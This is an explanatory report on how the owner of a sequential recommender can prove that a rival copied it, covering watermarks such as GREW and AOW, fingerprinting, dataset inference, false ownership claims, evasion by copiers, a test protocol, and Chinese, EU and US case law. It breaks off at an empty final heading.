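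Text watermarks have the same weakness. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that if a watermark happens to favor "Obama" after "Barack", a human text that repeats the name could look machine-made. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, using 100,000 Wikipedia passages and ten keys. False alarms were far more common than the Z-test predicted, and one ordinary but repetitive passage had a p-value of 10⁻²¹. When the researchers used an exact test and counted each combination of context and token only once, the predicted and actual rates matched almost perfectly.

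The errors are largest at the high thresholds an owner would rely on. In *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026), a related test that counted every repeat gave 0.48% of human-written Chinese texts a Z above 4, about 150 times the nominal rate. Counting repeats only once removed these false alarms.

For GREW, the equivalent would be to count each film once per seed. That should help where many users share a seed, but similar films would still share colours.

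The three clean models give a rough estimate of the real uncertainty. Their green shares differ from one third by 0.6, −3.4 and −1.1 percentage points, which is typically about 2.1 points. The formula gives a standard error of only 0.14 points for the two larger counts. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, but with 2.1 points as the standard error, the marked models are still between 5 and 12 standard errors above one third. A copy has to pass the same test, and its excess over one third is much smaller.

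### How much of the mark reaches a copy

Green items appear slightly too often in the marked lists, so a surrogate that a rival trains on those lists may learn to favour them. Zhou and colleagues copied their models with the 2021 method and report a Z of 5.06 for a copied BERT4Rec model and 6.47 for a copied SASRec model, both measured over the top 20 items. They conclude that any stolen copy remains "undeniably traceable".

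If those scores come from the same 120,800 recommendations, the copies recommended only 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points more green items than the baseline. The marked originals recommended 15 and 25 points more than their clean versions, so about 4% of the effect survived in the copies. One possible reason is that the colours change with each history, so the surrogate has few stable patterns to learn.

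Another copying test used different architectures for the target and surrogate (NARM and BERT4Rec). Its results include a confidence at several depths, equal to 1 − P, where P is the probability that an unmarked model would score as high.

| Items counted per user | Stated confidence | Corresponding Z | Implied excess of green items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 95.90% | 1.7 | 1.1 points |
| Top 5 | 99.65% | 2.7 | 0.7 points |
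| Top 10 | 99.94% | 3.2 | 0.6 points |
| Top 20 | 100.00% | 5.06 | 0.7 points |

(The 5.06 comes from the separate set of results above, probably for the same copy.)

The 95.90% is a confidence level, not a detection rate. It means that an unmarked model would do as well about once in 24 tries, and it falls far short of the paper's own threshold. The confidence increases down the table because the test counts more items, while the excess stays much the same. With enough items, even a tiny excess gives a confidence near 100%. On Steam, which has 334,542 users, an excess of 0.3 points among first recommendations gives a confidence that rounds to 100%.

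The green shares of clean models differed from the expected one third by up to 3.4 points, several times the excess in either copy. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and Zhou and colleagues don't give the green shares of the copies. If their baseline was one third, the copied SASRec model was 34.2% green, hardly more than the 33.9% of a clean one. If they used the clean models' rates, as they did for the originals, the copied BERT4Rec model was only about 30.6% green. An owner who expected one third would then calculate a Z of −20 and conclude that the rival hadn't copied the model.

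Zhou and colleagues also copied the unmarked models but report no Z for those copies. Those scores would show whether copying alone can produce an excess of this size.

The GREW paper also describes the method as a defence against copying, because copies agreed less with their targets when the targets were marked. Agreement@10 between target and copy was 0.326 with the mark and 0.424 without it for SASRec, and 0.419 against 0.498 for BERT4Rec. However, the copied BERT4Rec model predicted users' choices slightly better when its target was marked, with a Recall@10 of 0.771 against 0.754 on the lenient test with 100 random items.

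### The comparison with memorised sequences

In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues list 95.90% for GREW and 26.09% for AOW, but the two figures measure different things. The AOW figure is the Recall@1 that Zhang and colleagues published for a five-item mark after copying. It counts only the films that the copy ranked first, which makes GREW look far more durable, even though all four next films in AOW's mark were still in the copy's top five. Zhou and colleagues include that top-five result in a later table.

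Putting AOW on GREW's scale reverses their order. With 3,416 films, an unrelated model would get at least one first-place hit in four checks about 0.12% of the time, a confidence of 99.88%. If the checks were independent, all four would hit the top five by chance about 5 times in a trillion. Even if each hit made the next one 50% likely, the chance would be about 1 in 5,500, a confidence of 99.98%, compared with GREW's 99.65% for the top five.

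GREW's test was harder, since the copier used a different architecture from the target, while AOW's copier used the same one. GREW may also have an advantage on SASRec and NARM, where AOW lost nearly all its first-place hits, but Zhou and colleagues report no top-five or top-ten results for those copies.

### Why an owner has no clean version of the suspect

In an experiment, researchers can train the same recommender with and without the mark for comparison. In a dispute, the unmarked version would be the rival's recommender as it would have been without any copying. That is simply the suspected model if the rival is innocent, but it probably never existed if the rival is guilty.

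The owner's own clean model is a poor substitute. If the owner treated the clean BERT4Rec model's 29.9% as normal, the clean SASRec model would get a Z of about 30, even though both models were trained on the same data. A competitor's data and catalogue would add further differences.

Desyatirikov (2026) encountered this problem in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, which checked from outside whether Anthropic's Claude models watermark their text. The audit tested whether the models' word choices depended on the preceding digits. In Claude Fable, which Anthropic says it watermarks, the share of one word varied by 0.57 between contexts. But an open model with no watermark varied by 0.59 on a version of the same test.

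Better evidence came from a model that changed during the study. Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked in September 2026 and as marked by November, and its variation on identical prompts rose from 0.12 to 0.47. Desyatirikov concludes that attributing such an effect to a watermark requires comparisons within the same model. A recommender's owner could sometimes make such a comparison by regularly saving lists from competing services. If a competitor's green share jumped after a suspected theft, the earlier lists would be the unmarked baseline.

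Unlike the auditor, an owner also has the key. It could score the suspect's lists under the real key and under thousands of decoy keys that it never used to mark anything. Popular films and similar lists would affect the decoys in the same way, so the spread of their scores would show what is normal for those lists. For a model that wasn't copied from the owner's, the real key would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 9,999 decoys. The owner wouldn't have to send extra queries or build a clean model.

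As with a memorised sequence, the owner must choose the key at random and be able to prove that it chose it beforehand. The embeddings should also be independent of the key. GREW takes them from the model it is marking, so training under the real key could make popular films more or less likely to be green under that key than under a decoy. An owner could avoid this by taking the embeddings from an earlier clean model and drawing the key afterwards. Zhou and colleagues don't report a test with decoy keys.

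### When the thief has the files

GREW's published procedure takes the scores from the network, adds the boost and returns the new scores. A thief with the parameters and the code can delete that step, which leaves only whatever the parameters learned during training.

GREW also applies the boost during training. If training measures errors on the boosted scores, the network can reduce those errors by scoring green items slightly lower, which cancels part of the boost. The stolen model would then recommend too few green items once the thief removed the boost. If training measures errors on the original scores, the parameters may contain no trace of the key. Zhou and colleagues describe the signal as "deep into the model" but report no test with the boost removed.

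AOW is safer in this respect because the model's parameters store the sequence. An owner who preferred GREW could train a second model on the boosted lists and release that one, which would leave no separate step to delete. But if only about 4% of the effect survived, as in the copies above, the mark would be very weak from the start.

### What the owner needs for the test

To recolour the suspect's recommendations, the owner needs the key, the item embeddings and the history behind each list. The suspect's items must also match items in the owner's table, since an item without an embedding has no colour. GREW can ignore unmatched items and count the rest, so it works much better on a partly different catalogue than a five-film sequence does. Shuffling the lists or disguising a stolen item table doesn't affect the test, because it uses the owner's embeddings and ignores the order.

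The owner has to keep the exact embeddings used for colouring. Wang and Li tested text watermarks that also depend on embeddings, and one detector's success rate fell from 95% to below 4% when they replaced its embedding model with any of four others. Because retraining changes a recommender's embeddings, the owner needs a dated table for every release, or one fixed table used only for colouring.

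The owner may have to test every release if it doesn't know which one the rival copied, and each test adds another chance of a false match. Wang and Li recommend dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 365 daily releases, that raises the threshold from 4 to about 5.2, so the copied BERT4Rec model, which scored 5.06, would not reach it.

The number of lists depends on what the rival took. Even if the formula's assumptions held, a Z of 4 would require the following:

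| Suspect | Lists of 20 needed |
|---|---|
| Marked SASRec, boost still in place | 3 |
| Marked BERT4Rec, boost still in place | 14 |
| Copy of SASRec | About 2,300 |
| Copy of BERT4Rec | About 3,800 |

An owner could collect 14 lists from a live service in an afternoon. Collecting 3,800, each from an account with a known history, would be closer in effort to copying the rival's recommender, and the rival might block the accounts before the owner finished.

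## When does behavioural evidence fail or accuse the wrong party?

Even with enough of a rival's recommendation lists, an owner must show that an honest competitor would not have produced similar ones. Independent recommenders resemble one another for ordinary reasons, so a dishonest owner can choose tests that would flag any good model as a copy. A real copier can change its service until a test no longer flags it.

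### How much honest recommenders agree

Popular items account for much of the overlap between any two services. Suppose two film services each independently put the same hit on 60% of their lists. Both will then recommend it to the same user 36% of the time. If each puts an obscure film on 0.1% of its lists, both will recommend it to the same user about once in a million times. Agreement@k counts the two matches equally, so an owner should look at the rare ones separately. Even rare matches can occur without copying, because any service recommending films to a fan of silent westerns has few titles to choose from.

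Competitors may also have built on the same public code, such as X's. Many people use more than one service, so two models can learn from the same person's habits. Services that work from the same film descriptions could make especially similar recommendations. When *Collaborative Filtering vs. Content-Based Filtering* (2019) compared algorithms on MovieLens, the two that matched items by their content produced very similar lists.

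No published study seems to measure how closely two separate companies' recommenders agree. The nearest experiments train the same recommender twice, as *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) did with different random starting values. Accuracy almost always changed by less than 1%, but the rankings differed considerably.

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, kept the random numbers fixed and deleted a single interaction from the training data. In one test with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, Recall@10 moved only from 0.8976 to 0.8968. The rankings moved much more. On a dataset of check-ins at 5,597 places, the LSTM's rankings before and after a deletion had a similarity of 0.78, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones about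 0.5. That scale seems to cover the whole ranking fairly evenly, so it doesn't show how many of the top ten changed. (At the setting the paper recommends, which favours the top of the list, random rankings would score close to zero.)

Oh et al. point out that training rewards a model for ranking the right item highly, but not for how it orders the other items. This helps an owner because, if independent training leaves that order largely to chance, finding the same order in a rival's model suggests copying.

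*From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) compared models that rank molecules as possible drugs, using training runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs were about equally accurate, but their top-ten lists from a catalogue of 468 molecules had only 2.2 molecules in common on average, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) found similar instability in models that predict missing facts, and any one source of randomness in training was enough to cause it.

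New data also changes the lists. In *Dynamic Collaborative Filtering for Matrix- and Tensor-based Recommender Systems* (2023), the top-five lists of two matrix models on MovieLens-20M had stability scores of 0.65 and 0.67 from one time step to the next, where 1 would mean no change. The owner therefore needs its dated copies of the model to compare lists as well as parameters.

The closest thing to a comparison between competitors comes from chatbots. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the brands that two AI providers recommended. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of different items on the two lists together. For lists of equal length,

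Agreement = 2J / (1 + J),

where J is the Jaccard index. The two providers scored 0.35, which is an agreement of about 0.52. Repeating a prompt with the same model gave 0.50 to 0.61, or an agreement of 0.67 to 0.76.

By comparison, copies in the 2021 extraction experiments had an average Agreement@10 of 0.574. The tasks are too different to compare the figures directly, but agreement of one-half isn't suspicious in itself. An owner needs to know how much its model agrees with independent models and with a retrained version of itself. A copy should usually score between the two.

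### Fingerprints developed for images and text

A fingerprint is a behaviour the model already has, so an owner can use one without having added a watermark. For an image classifier, the owner might alter a picture slightly until the model mislabels it. A copy will often repeat the mistake, while an independent model should still label the picture correctly.

*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing such pictures. A mistake the model only just makes is distinctive, but a little fine-tuning can remove it. Confident mistakes survive fine-tuning better, but independent models are more likely to make them too.

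IrisFP therefore tries each fingerprint on two groups of reference models, one copied and one independent. It keeps the fingerprints that best separate the groups and gives each its own threshold:

threshold = (m₁/s₁ + m₂/s₂) / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂),

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' match rate, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the independent models. Suppose copies match 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models 20%, with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is then 40%. It lies closer to the independent models because their results vary less.

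In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of reference models by also using snapshots saved during training. They tested five kinds of model, none of them a recommender. The probability that a copied model scored higher than an independent one ranged from 0.80 for predicting the properties of molecules to 0.98 for generating housing data. At 0.80, the test would rank the independent model above the copy in one pair out of five. The method finds its test inputs by adjusting numbers slightly, which doesn't work directly on a history of item IDs.

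TOPF, a fingerprint for language models, may be easier to adapt. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, collect a suspect's answers and calculate how probable each word is under the owner's model and under three unrelated models. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it is relatively closer to the owner's model. At a threshold that wrongly flags 3% of independent models, TOPF caught 89% to 93% of derivatives of three reasoning models and 54% to 100% of derivatives of three ordinary language models. These derivatives were altered or repackaged versions of the original and did not include models trained on its answers, which would be harder to catch.

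A recommender's owner could calculate the probability of a suspect's lists in the same way, for instance with Sim4Rec's training formula. Under the owner's model, Ana's list of three films from a catalogue of five has a probability of 0.038. If an independent model gives it 0.028, the list favours the owner's model by a factor of about 1.4. A popular film that both models rank highly raises both probabilities, so it hardly affects the ratio. Many lists together could provide strong evidence, but only if the comparison includes independent models trained on similar users.

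### When similar data looks like stolen data

Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's data. For images, the owner measures how much each training picture must change before the suspect model gives it a different label. The change needed tends to be larger for pictures the model trained on. The owner then runs the same test on public pictures and checks whether the difference is statistically significant.

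Dataset inference can flag a model as stolen even when that model never used the owner's data. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) split a public collection of small photographs into two halves with no pictures in common. They fine-tuned one model on each half, starting from different networks. Dataset inference flagged each model as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. It even flagged a model with only 64% accuracy, which they had fine-tuned on noisy pictures.

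Such tiny p-values rule out chance, but not similar training data. If a dataset is split in half, photographs of cats in one half resemble those in the other, so a model trained on either half will classify both confidently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found an independent model that scored 90 out of 100 on dataset inference, while a model derived from the owner's scored 73, so any threshold low enough to flag the derived model would also have flagged the independent one.

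Recommenders could easily have the same problem. If two film services both attract thriller fans, each will predict the other's customers well. A fairer test would compare how well the rival's model predicts customers in the owner's training data with how well it predicts similar customers whom the owner left out. If it predicts both groups equally well, the test gives no evidence that the rival used the owner's data. The owner should also exclude people who use both services, since the rival may have learned their habits legitimately.

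Holmes tries to separate general skill from what a model learned from particular data. The owner trains one altered version of its model that keeps the general skill but loses what it memorised about certain pictures, and another without the pictures the original learned best. A classifier then learns to recognise what only the original has. The method requires the suspect model's predicted probabilities, which consumer feeds usually hide.

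| Method | Models in the published tests | What the owner needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| IrisFP | Image classifiers | Labels |
| LiteGuard | Images, proteins, housing data, molecules, weather | The model's output, usually as numbers |
| TOPF | Language models | Text |
| Dataset inference, Holmes | Image classifiers | Labels or probabilities |

### How a dishonest owner can make a false claim

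The easiest way to make a false claim is to choose the test after seeing the suspect model's recommendations. Suppose two recommenders, neither copied from the other, give the same first recommendation for 20% of user histories. An owner that tries 1,000 histories on both will find about 200 matches. The owner could then present 50 of those as its secret fingerprint, and the rival's model would match all 50.

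The owner can prevent this with a dated commitment, by depositing a hash of its model, key and test histories with a third party or on a public record. It reveals the contents only in a dispute, when any later change would make them fail to match the hash. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

An owner can still prepare a test in advance that future models will pass. Liu and colleagues altered pictures until several of their own models agreed on a wrong label, then used the pictures to claim ownership of models they had never seen. Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, gave the expected wrong answer for 68% of the pictures, above the 59% that one well-known watermark required at its strictest threshold for calling a model stolen. There were only two possible labels, so matches were easier to get than they would be with a catalogue of thousands of items.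 But similar claims passed an intermediate threshold for all six ownership tests in the study, and preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the models.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, took the opposite approach and made pictures unusually easy, so that all competent models would give similar answers. With one fingerprinting method, tested on photographs of dogs, the average distance between the owner's model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. The average distance for models derived from the owner's was 0.108, so the independent models now appeared more closely related to the owner's model than the derived ones did.

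A recommender's owner could try the same trick with viewing histories that contain the first two films of a trilogy. Most good recommenders would suggest the third, so a few hundred such histories would make almost any competitor look like a copy. No experiment seems to have tested this, but the trick needs no technical skill.

Shao and colleagues respond by having the owner choose a signature in advance, such as a string of pluses and minuses. The owner then alters the test pictures until its model's outputs reproduce that signature. A suspect model has to match the signature, so resembling the owner's model is not enough. In their tests, this caught every derived model and flagged no independent ones. AOW also fixes the answer in advance, because the owner chooses the film that follows the hidden sequence before training the model to recommend it.

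A thief can also add a second watermark to a stolen recommender and then accuse the owner of copying it. Testing both models for both marks usually shows what happened:

| | Owner's mark | Thief's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's original | Present | Absent |
| Thief's copy | Present | Present |

The dated deposits provide a further check, since a thief can't mark a model before obtaining it. They protect only owners who made a deposit before the theft. If the thief makes a deposit first, the dates support the thief's claim.

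Deposit dates also don't show how many marks an owner has registered. An owner that deposits 1,000 two-item AOW marks for a MovieLens model can expect about three to match an innocent competitor's model by chance. The owner could then disclose only the marks that matched, so whoever holds the deposits has to count all of them.

A neutral tester can prevent most of these tricks by choosing the test. For AOW, the tester would pick each film at random from the bottom of the clean model's ranking, and for GREW it would draw the key. The owner would have to involve the tester in every release, even though few releases lead to a dispute. A fingerprint can wait until a dispute arises, because it doesn't require changing the model.

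Liu and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which the judge trains several independent control models and rejects any claim that would also make those models look stolen. An owner that can query the control models could design a test that flags the rival's model but not the controls, so the judge should keep the controls private and limit the number of claims.

The controls also help to set the threshold. For one image watermark, independent models matched at most 10% of the test pictures, while derived models matched at least 48%. A threshold of 10% would favour owners and one of 48% would favour the accused. Liu and colleagues consider the midpoint, 29%, the most sensible.

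### How a copier can lose the mark

An accused service can often take steps that make a test fail while keeping what it copied. Honest services take many of the same steps for business reasons, so taking them is not evidence of guilt.

**Filtering queries.** To avoid detection, a copier's service could return a list of popular films whenever a viewing history looks strange. The stolen model would not flag an AOW sequence, because it has memorised it, but a second model trained on the copier's own users would. Real customers with unusual tastes would get worse lists. GREW is harder to avoid this way because its test uses ordinary histories.

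**Changing the catalogue.** If a rival carries 80% of the owner's films, chosen at random, all five films of an AOW mark will be available only 33% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since the films are obscure. Four separate two-film marks would be safer, because each has a 64% chance of surviving and the owner would lose all four less than 2% of the time.

A copier could re-rank the stolen model's top 100 items with a model of its own. This would erase a GREW mark almost completely, because the boost changes only the order of those items. An AOW mark would also weaken, because an independent model would push the obscure film down the list.

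If a copier fills half of each list from the stolen model and half from its own, GREW's excess of green items falls by half, so the owner needs four times as many lists to reach the same Z. For a surrogate of SASRec, that raises the number from about 2,300 to 9,200. A copier that recommends only items both models rank highly would remove the AOW mark.

Fine-tuning on enough new data removed an AOW watermark, so routine nightly retraining could too. The owner should therefore start saving the rival's recommendation lists as soon as it suspects theft.

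Some marks never reach a surrogate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTracer* that image classifiers use different neurons for unusual watermark pictures than for ordinary ones. A copier's queries resemble ordinary pictures, so the surrogate learns little about the mark. DeepTracer instead builds its test pictures from ordinary ones and keeps those that work on the owner's model and on a trial copy, but not on a clean model. An owner could select hidden film sequences in the same way, but would then need to check them on other clean models, because the sequences were chosen not to work on the first one.

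### What a positive result is worth

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if few of the suspects are copies. Suppose an owner tests 10,000 recommenders, of which 2% are copies. The test catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Others | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

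Of the 288 positive results, 190 come from copies, so about 66% of positives are correct. If the test caught 90% of copies and wrongly flagged 3% of other models, which is roughly TOPF's performance on reasoning models, 38% of positives would be correct.

Other evidence can change how likely copying seems before any test. If an engineer had just moved to the rival with a copy of the files, the owner might put the chance of copying at 50%, and a positive result would then raise it to 99%. A second positive test would also help, but it would add little if it could fail for the same reason as the first, such as by mistaking popular films for copying.

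A negative result from the same test would lower the chance of copying from 2% to 0.1%. But if copiers knew how to evade the test and it caught only 30% of them, a negative result would lower the chance only to 1.4%, so it would be very weak evidence that a service had not copied the model.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also hard to establish. If a test flags none of five independent models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent models with no false alarms, and few owners could find or train that many. Owners can use decoy keys to measure how often GREW's test would match by chance, but not to test other explanations for a match, such as a shared supplier.

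### A test protocol

The following procedure would answer most of these objections. It works best if the owner starts before anyone copies the model.

1. Before each release, a neutral tester draws the secret key or sequence at random. The owner deposits a dated hash of the mark, the model, the item table and the rule for deciding a match. The tester records every deposit, including those the owner never uses.
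2. When the owner becomes suspicious, the tester begins saving the rival's lists from ordinary accounts, before the owner complains. It also saves lists from other competitors.
3. The tester decides in writing which histories to use, how many lists to collect, how far down each list to look and what threshold to apply. If the owner wants to test several releases, the threshold allows for the extra chances of a false match.
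4. The tester assembles control models. These include independent recommenders with similar users and catalogues, recommenders built on the same public code, and a retrained version of the owner's model without the mark. The tester also makes surrogates of the marked and unmarked models, to see what copying does to the result.
5. The tester mixes the test histories with ordinary ones and sends them to every model in the same way. The person who scores the lists does not know which model belongs to the accused. For a mark with a key, that person also scores the lists under at least 9,999 decoy keys.
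6. If the rival claims a mark of its own, the tester checks both models for both marks and compares the deposit dates.
7. If the rival hands over its model, the tester runs it without promotions, filters or a second ranking step. The tester also checks that the model can account for the lists saved from the live service.
8. The tester reports every result, including failed tests, with the detection and false-alarm rates and their uncertainty. The rival can then explain a match by showing, for example, that it licensed the data, used a public release or bought from the same supplier.

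## What must an owner prove in court?

An owner who shows a convincing match between two recommenders may still lose a lawsuit. The owner also has to show that the law protects what the rival copied, and usually that the rival got it wrongfully. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case, a telephone company had planted made-up entries in its directory to catch copiers, and four of those entries appeared in a competitor's book. The copying was clear, but the telephone company lost because names and phone numbers are facts, which copyright doesn't cover.

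### Which claims cover which parts

Trade-secret law can cover code, parameters and data. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Sheng and Ke, 2026) lists three requirements for a trade secret in China: the information is not publicly known, it has commercial value, and its holder has taken measures to keep it confidential. American and EU law have much the same requirements. The owner must also prove that the rival acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly, which is usually harder.

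Copyright covers code that people write. In February 2025 Meishe, a Beijing software company, announced that China's Supreme People's Court had awarded it 82.668 million RMB against ByteDance for copyright infringement and trade-secret misappropriation, according to SLW's *Supreme People’s Court*. Copyright is harder to claim for parameters because a training program produces them. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that, in the dispute over Douyin's animation model, the Beijing court protected the model under unfair competition law but not copyright. American copyright requires a human author, and no American court seems to have ruled on trained parameters. 廖's *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (2026) argues for protecting parameters as a separate kind of property.

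Interaction data consists mostly of facts, so copyright rarely helps. The EU has a separate right for anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. But in *British Horseracing Board* (2004) the European Court of Justice ruled that investment in creating the data doesn't count. A film service could argue that it obtained its users' viewing records. That argument would be harder to make for its recommendation lists, which its own model created.

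| Claim | Code | Parameters | Interaction data | Recommendation lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Yes, if secret | Yes, if secret | Yes, if secret | Perhaps a very large collection |
| Copyright | Yes | Doubtful | Rarely | Doubtful |
| EU database right | No | Doubtful | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Chinese unfair competition law | Possibly | Yes, in the Douyin case | Yes, in some cases | Apparently untested |

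A contract can cover any of these, but only against someone who agreed to it. A patent protects a method even against a rival who invented it independently. But the owner has to publish the method to get a patent, and patents on recommenders are hard to defend. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), an American appeals court rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. A patent on a transformer design might also not cover a surrogate that uses a recurrent network.

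### Why a rival may lawfully imitate a recommender

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. The Act expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out how something was made by studying it). EU law also allows independent discovery and lets anyone observe, study, take apart or test a publicly available product. Chinese courts recognise both defences, but someone who first got the secret improperly can't then claim to have reverse engineered it.

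A trade secret can last forever without being published, while a patent expires after 20 years and requires its owner to publish the invention. If trade-secret law also stopped people from working the secret out for themselves, hardly anyone would bother with patents.

Because of these defences, similar recommendations alone don't prove a wrong. Two film services with similar customers can arrive at similar lists without either having seen the other's. Even if the owner rules that out and shows that the rival trained a surrogate, the rival can call this reverse engineering. That is a serious argument, but courts haven't settled whether sending queries to someone else's server counts as testing a "product".

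The dispute between SAS and World Programming shows how much the answer can depend on the country. World Programming bought a learning edition of SAS's statistics software, studied how it behaved, and wrote its own program to give the same results. In 2012 the European Court of Justice ruled that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licensee may study a program to learn the ideas behind it. American courts found that World Programming had breached a licence that barred reverse engineering, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $79 million for the breach and for fraud.

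### When mass querying was improper

The closest American case to model extraction concerns insurance quotes. Compulife sells software that compares life-insurance prices using an encrypted database of rates, which it gets from insurers every month, often before they are public. Anyone could request free quotes on its website. Competitors used a program to collect somewhere between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes and put them on their own sites.

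Compulife lost the first trial, but in 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the copyright and trade-secret rulings and sent them back to the trial court (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*). According to Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020), the court thought that looking up quotes by hand would generally be acceptable but that automated collection of much of the database could be improper. McCarthy, in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, called the decision the first federal appeals ruling in over five years to expand liability for scraping websites.

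Compulife won its trade-secret claim at the second trial, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2024. The defendants owed $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that amount in punitive damages. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), Judge Brasher explained that individual quotes might not be secret but the whole compilation could be, since nobody could realistically collect it by hand. He also confirmed that a method can be improper even if no other law forbids it, and compared the scraping to the secret aerial photography of a factory in a 1970 case.

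An owner whose recommender had answered a million suspicious requests would certainly cite this case. The defendants had pointed out that Compulife never limited how many quotes a visitor could request, but this did not persuade the court. Each quote came from Compulife's secret rates, so collecting millions of quotes meant collecting much of the database. The comparison is weaker for a recommender, because recommendation lists are not pieces of the item table and a surrogate has its own parameters. The owner would have to argue that the secret is the model's learned behaviour, or the full collection of lists it could produce, and no court seems to have accepted that.

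The defendants had also misbehaved in ways a careful rival could avoid. One of them got Compulife's software by pretending to work with a licensee, and the scraping program copied the order of Compulife's own code. Brasher stressed this deception and wrote that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate". A rival using a few honest accounts would be in a better position than one using thousands of fake viewers. The ruling also binds only those federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

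The same case shows that copying code can be hard to punish. The defendants had copied 84% of Compulife's code, but once the trial judge removed everything that copyright didn't protect, only 27 of 347 lines were left, or 7.8%. A variable called "BirthYear", for instance, was too obvious to count as original. The appeals court sent the copyright claim back again because the judge hadn't considered the arrangement of the code as a whole. Two recommenders built from the same public SASRec code would raise the same problem, because they would share a lot of code that neither company wrote.

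### Terms of service and distillation

A service's terms can forbid automated collection, or training a competing model on its recommendations. If a rival agrees to those terms and breaks them, the owner has to connect the queries to the rival, for instance through server logs and payment records, but doesn't have to prove that the two models are alike. Tracing the queries is much easier than measuring how many green items a surrogate recommends.

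American courts don't always enforce such terms. The lyrics website Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. It sued Google for breach of its terms of service, saying the pattern had appeared in Google's search results. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The judges treated the complaint as one about copying, which copyright law governs, and Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. Other American courts have enforced contracts against copying. In the EU, under *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a website can use a contract to restrict the use of a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects.

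The owner of a recommender could face the same problem as Genius if it sued over lists that it doesn't own either. A ban on training a competing model might fare better in court than a ban on copying, because it restricts what the rival does with the lists. But anyone who browses a shop without an account may never have agreed to the ban. And if a contractor collected the lists, the rival itself may not have broken any contract.

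In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American language models on an industrial scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is common and not illegal in itself. There seems to be no court ruling yet on whether distilling a model from its outputs misappropriates a trade secret, so a government accusation gives a recommender's owner little to rely on.

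### Chinese rulings on algorithms and model parameters

A Shenzhen court has protected Zhisou's recommendation algorithm as a trade secret. Zhisou's app offered personalised recommendations and automatic summaries. Guangsu Woniu, whose development team overlapped with Zhisou's, used substantially the same algorithm to raise money and launch a competing app. Guangsu Woniu argued that the algorithm couldn't be secret because it was built entirely from published models.

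The court disagreed, according to *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026). Zhisou had tested as many as ten thousand algorithms before settling on which models to use, in what order and with what weights. The court treated that selection as the secret. 吴 and 郑 describe the case as China's first to protect an algorithm as a trade secret, and the Supreme People's Court listed it as a model case in early 2025. They advise companies to keep records of which models they tried and how they adjusted the parameters, as proof of both the work and the secret.

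The ruling suggests that ranking weights like X's could be a trade secret in China if the company hasn't published them on GitHub. In another Chinese case, a company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech recordings, and a competitor offered 200 hours of them as a free download. The first court found a trade secret. The appeal court found that those 200 hours were no longer secret, because the company had already published the download channel and training method on its own website. The company still won, because the competitor had ignored the open licence's terms and used the data to attract users, which the court considered unfair competition.

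Douyin also relied on unfair competition law, seeking more than 5 million RMB. It launched its animation effect on 15 June 2020, and Yiruike launched a very similar one seven weeks later. According to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the Beijing court considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the two models' structures and parameters were, and whether Yiruike had evidence of its own research. It concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly.

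The court applied Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on good faith and business ethics. A company can rely on this clause without proving that its model is secret, which makes it useful for models that anyone can extract from a phone. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a surrogate. The court objected that Yiruike had saved the cost of both drawing training data and training a model. A rival that distils a recommender saves on data but still has to train its own model.

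### When the accused company has to explain itself

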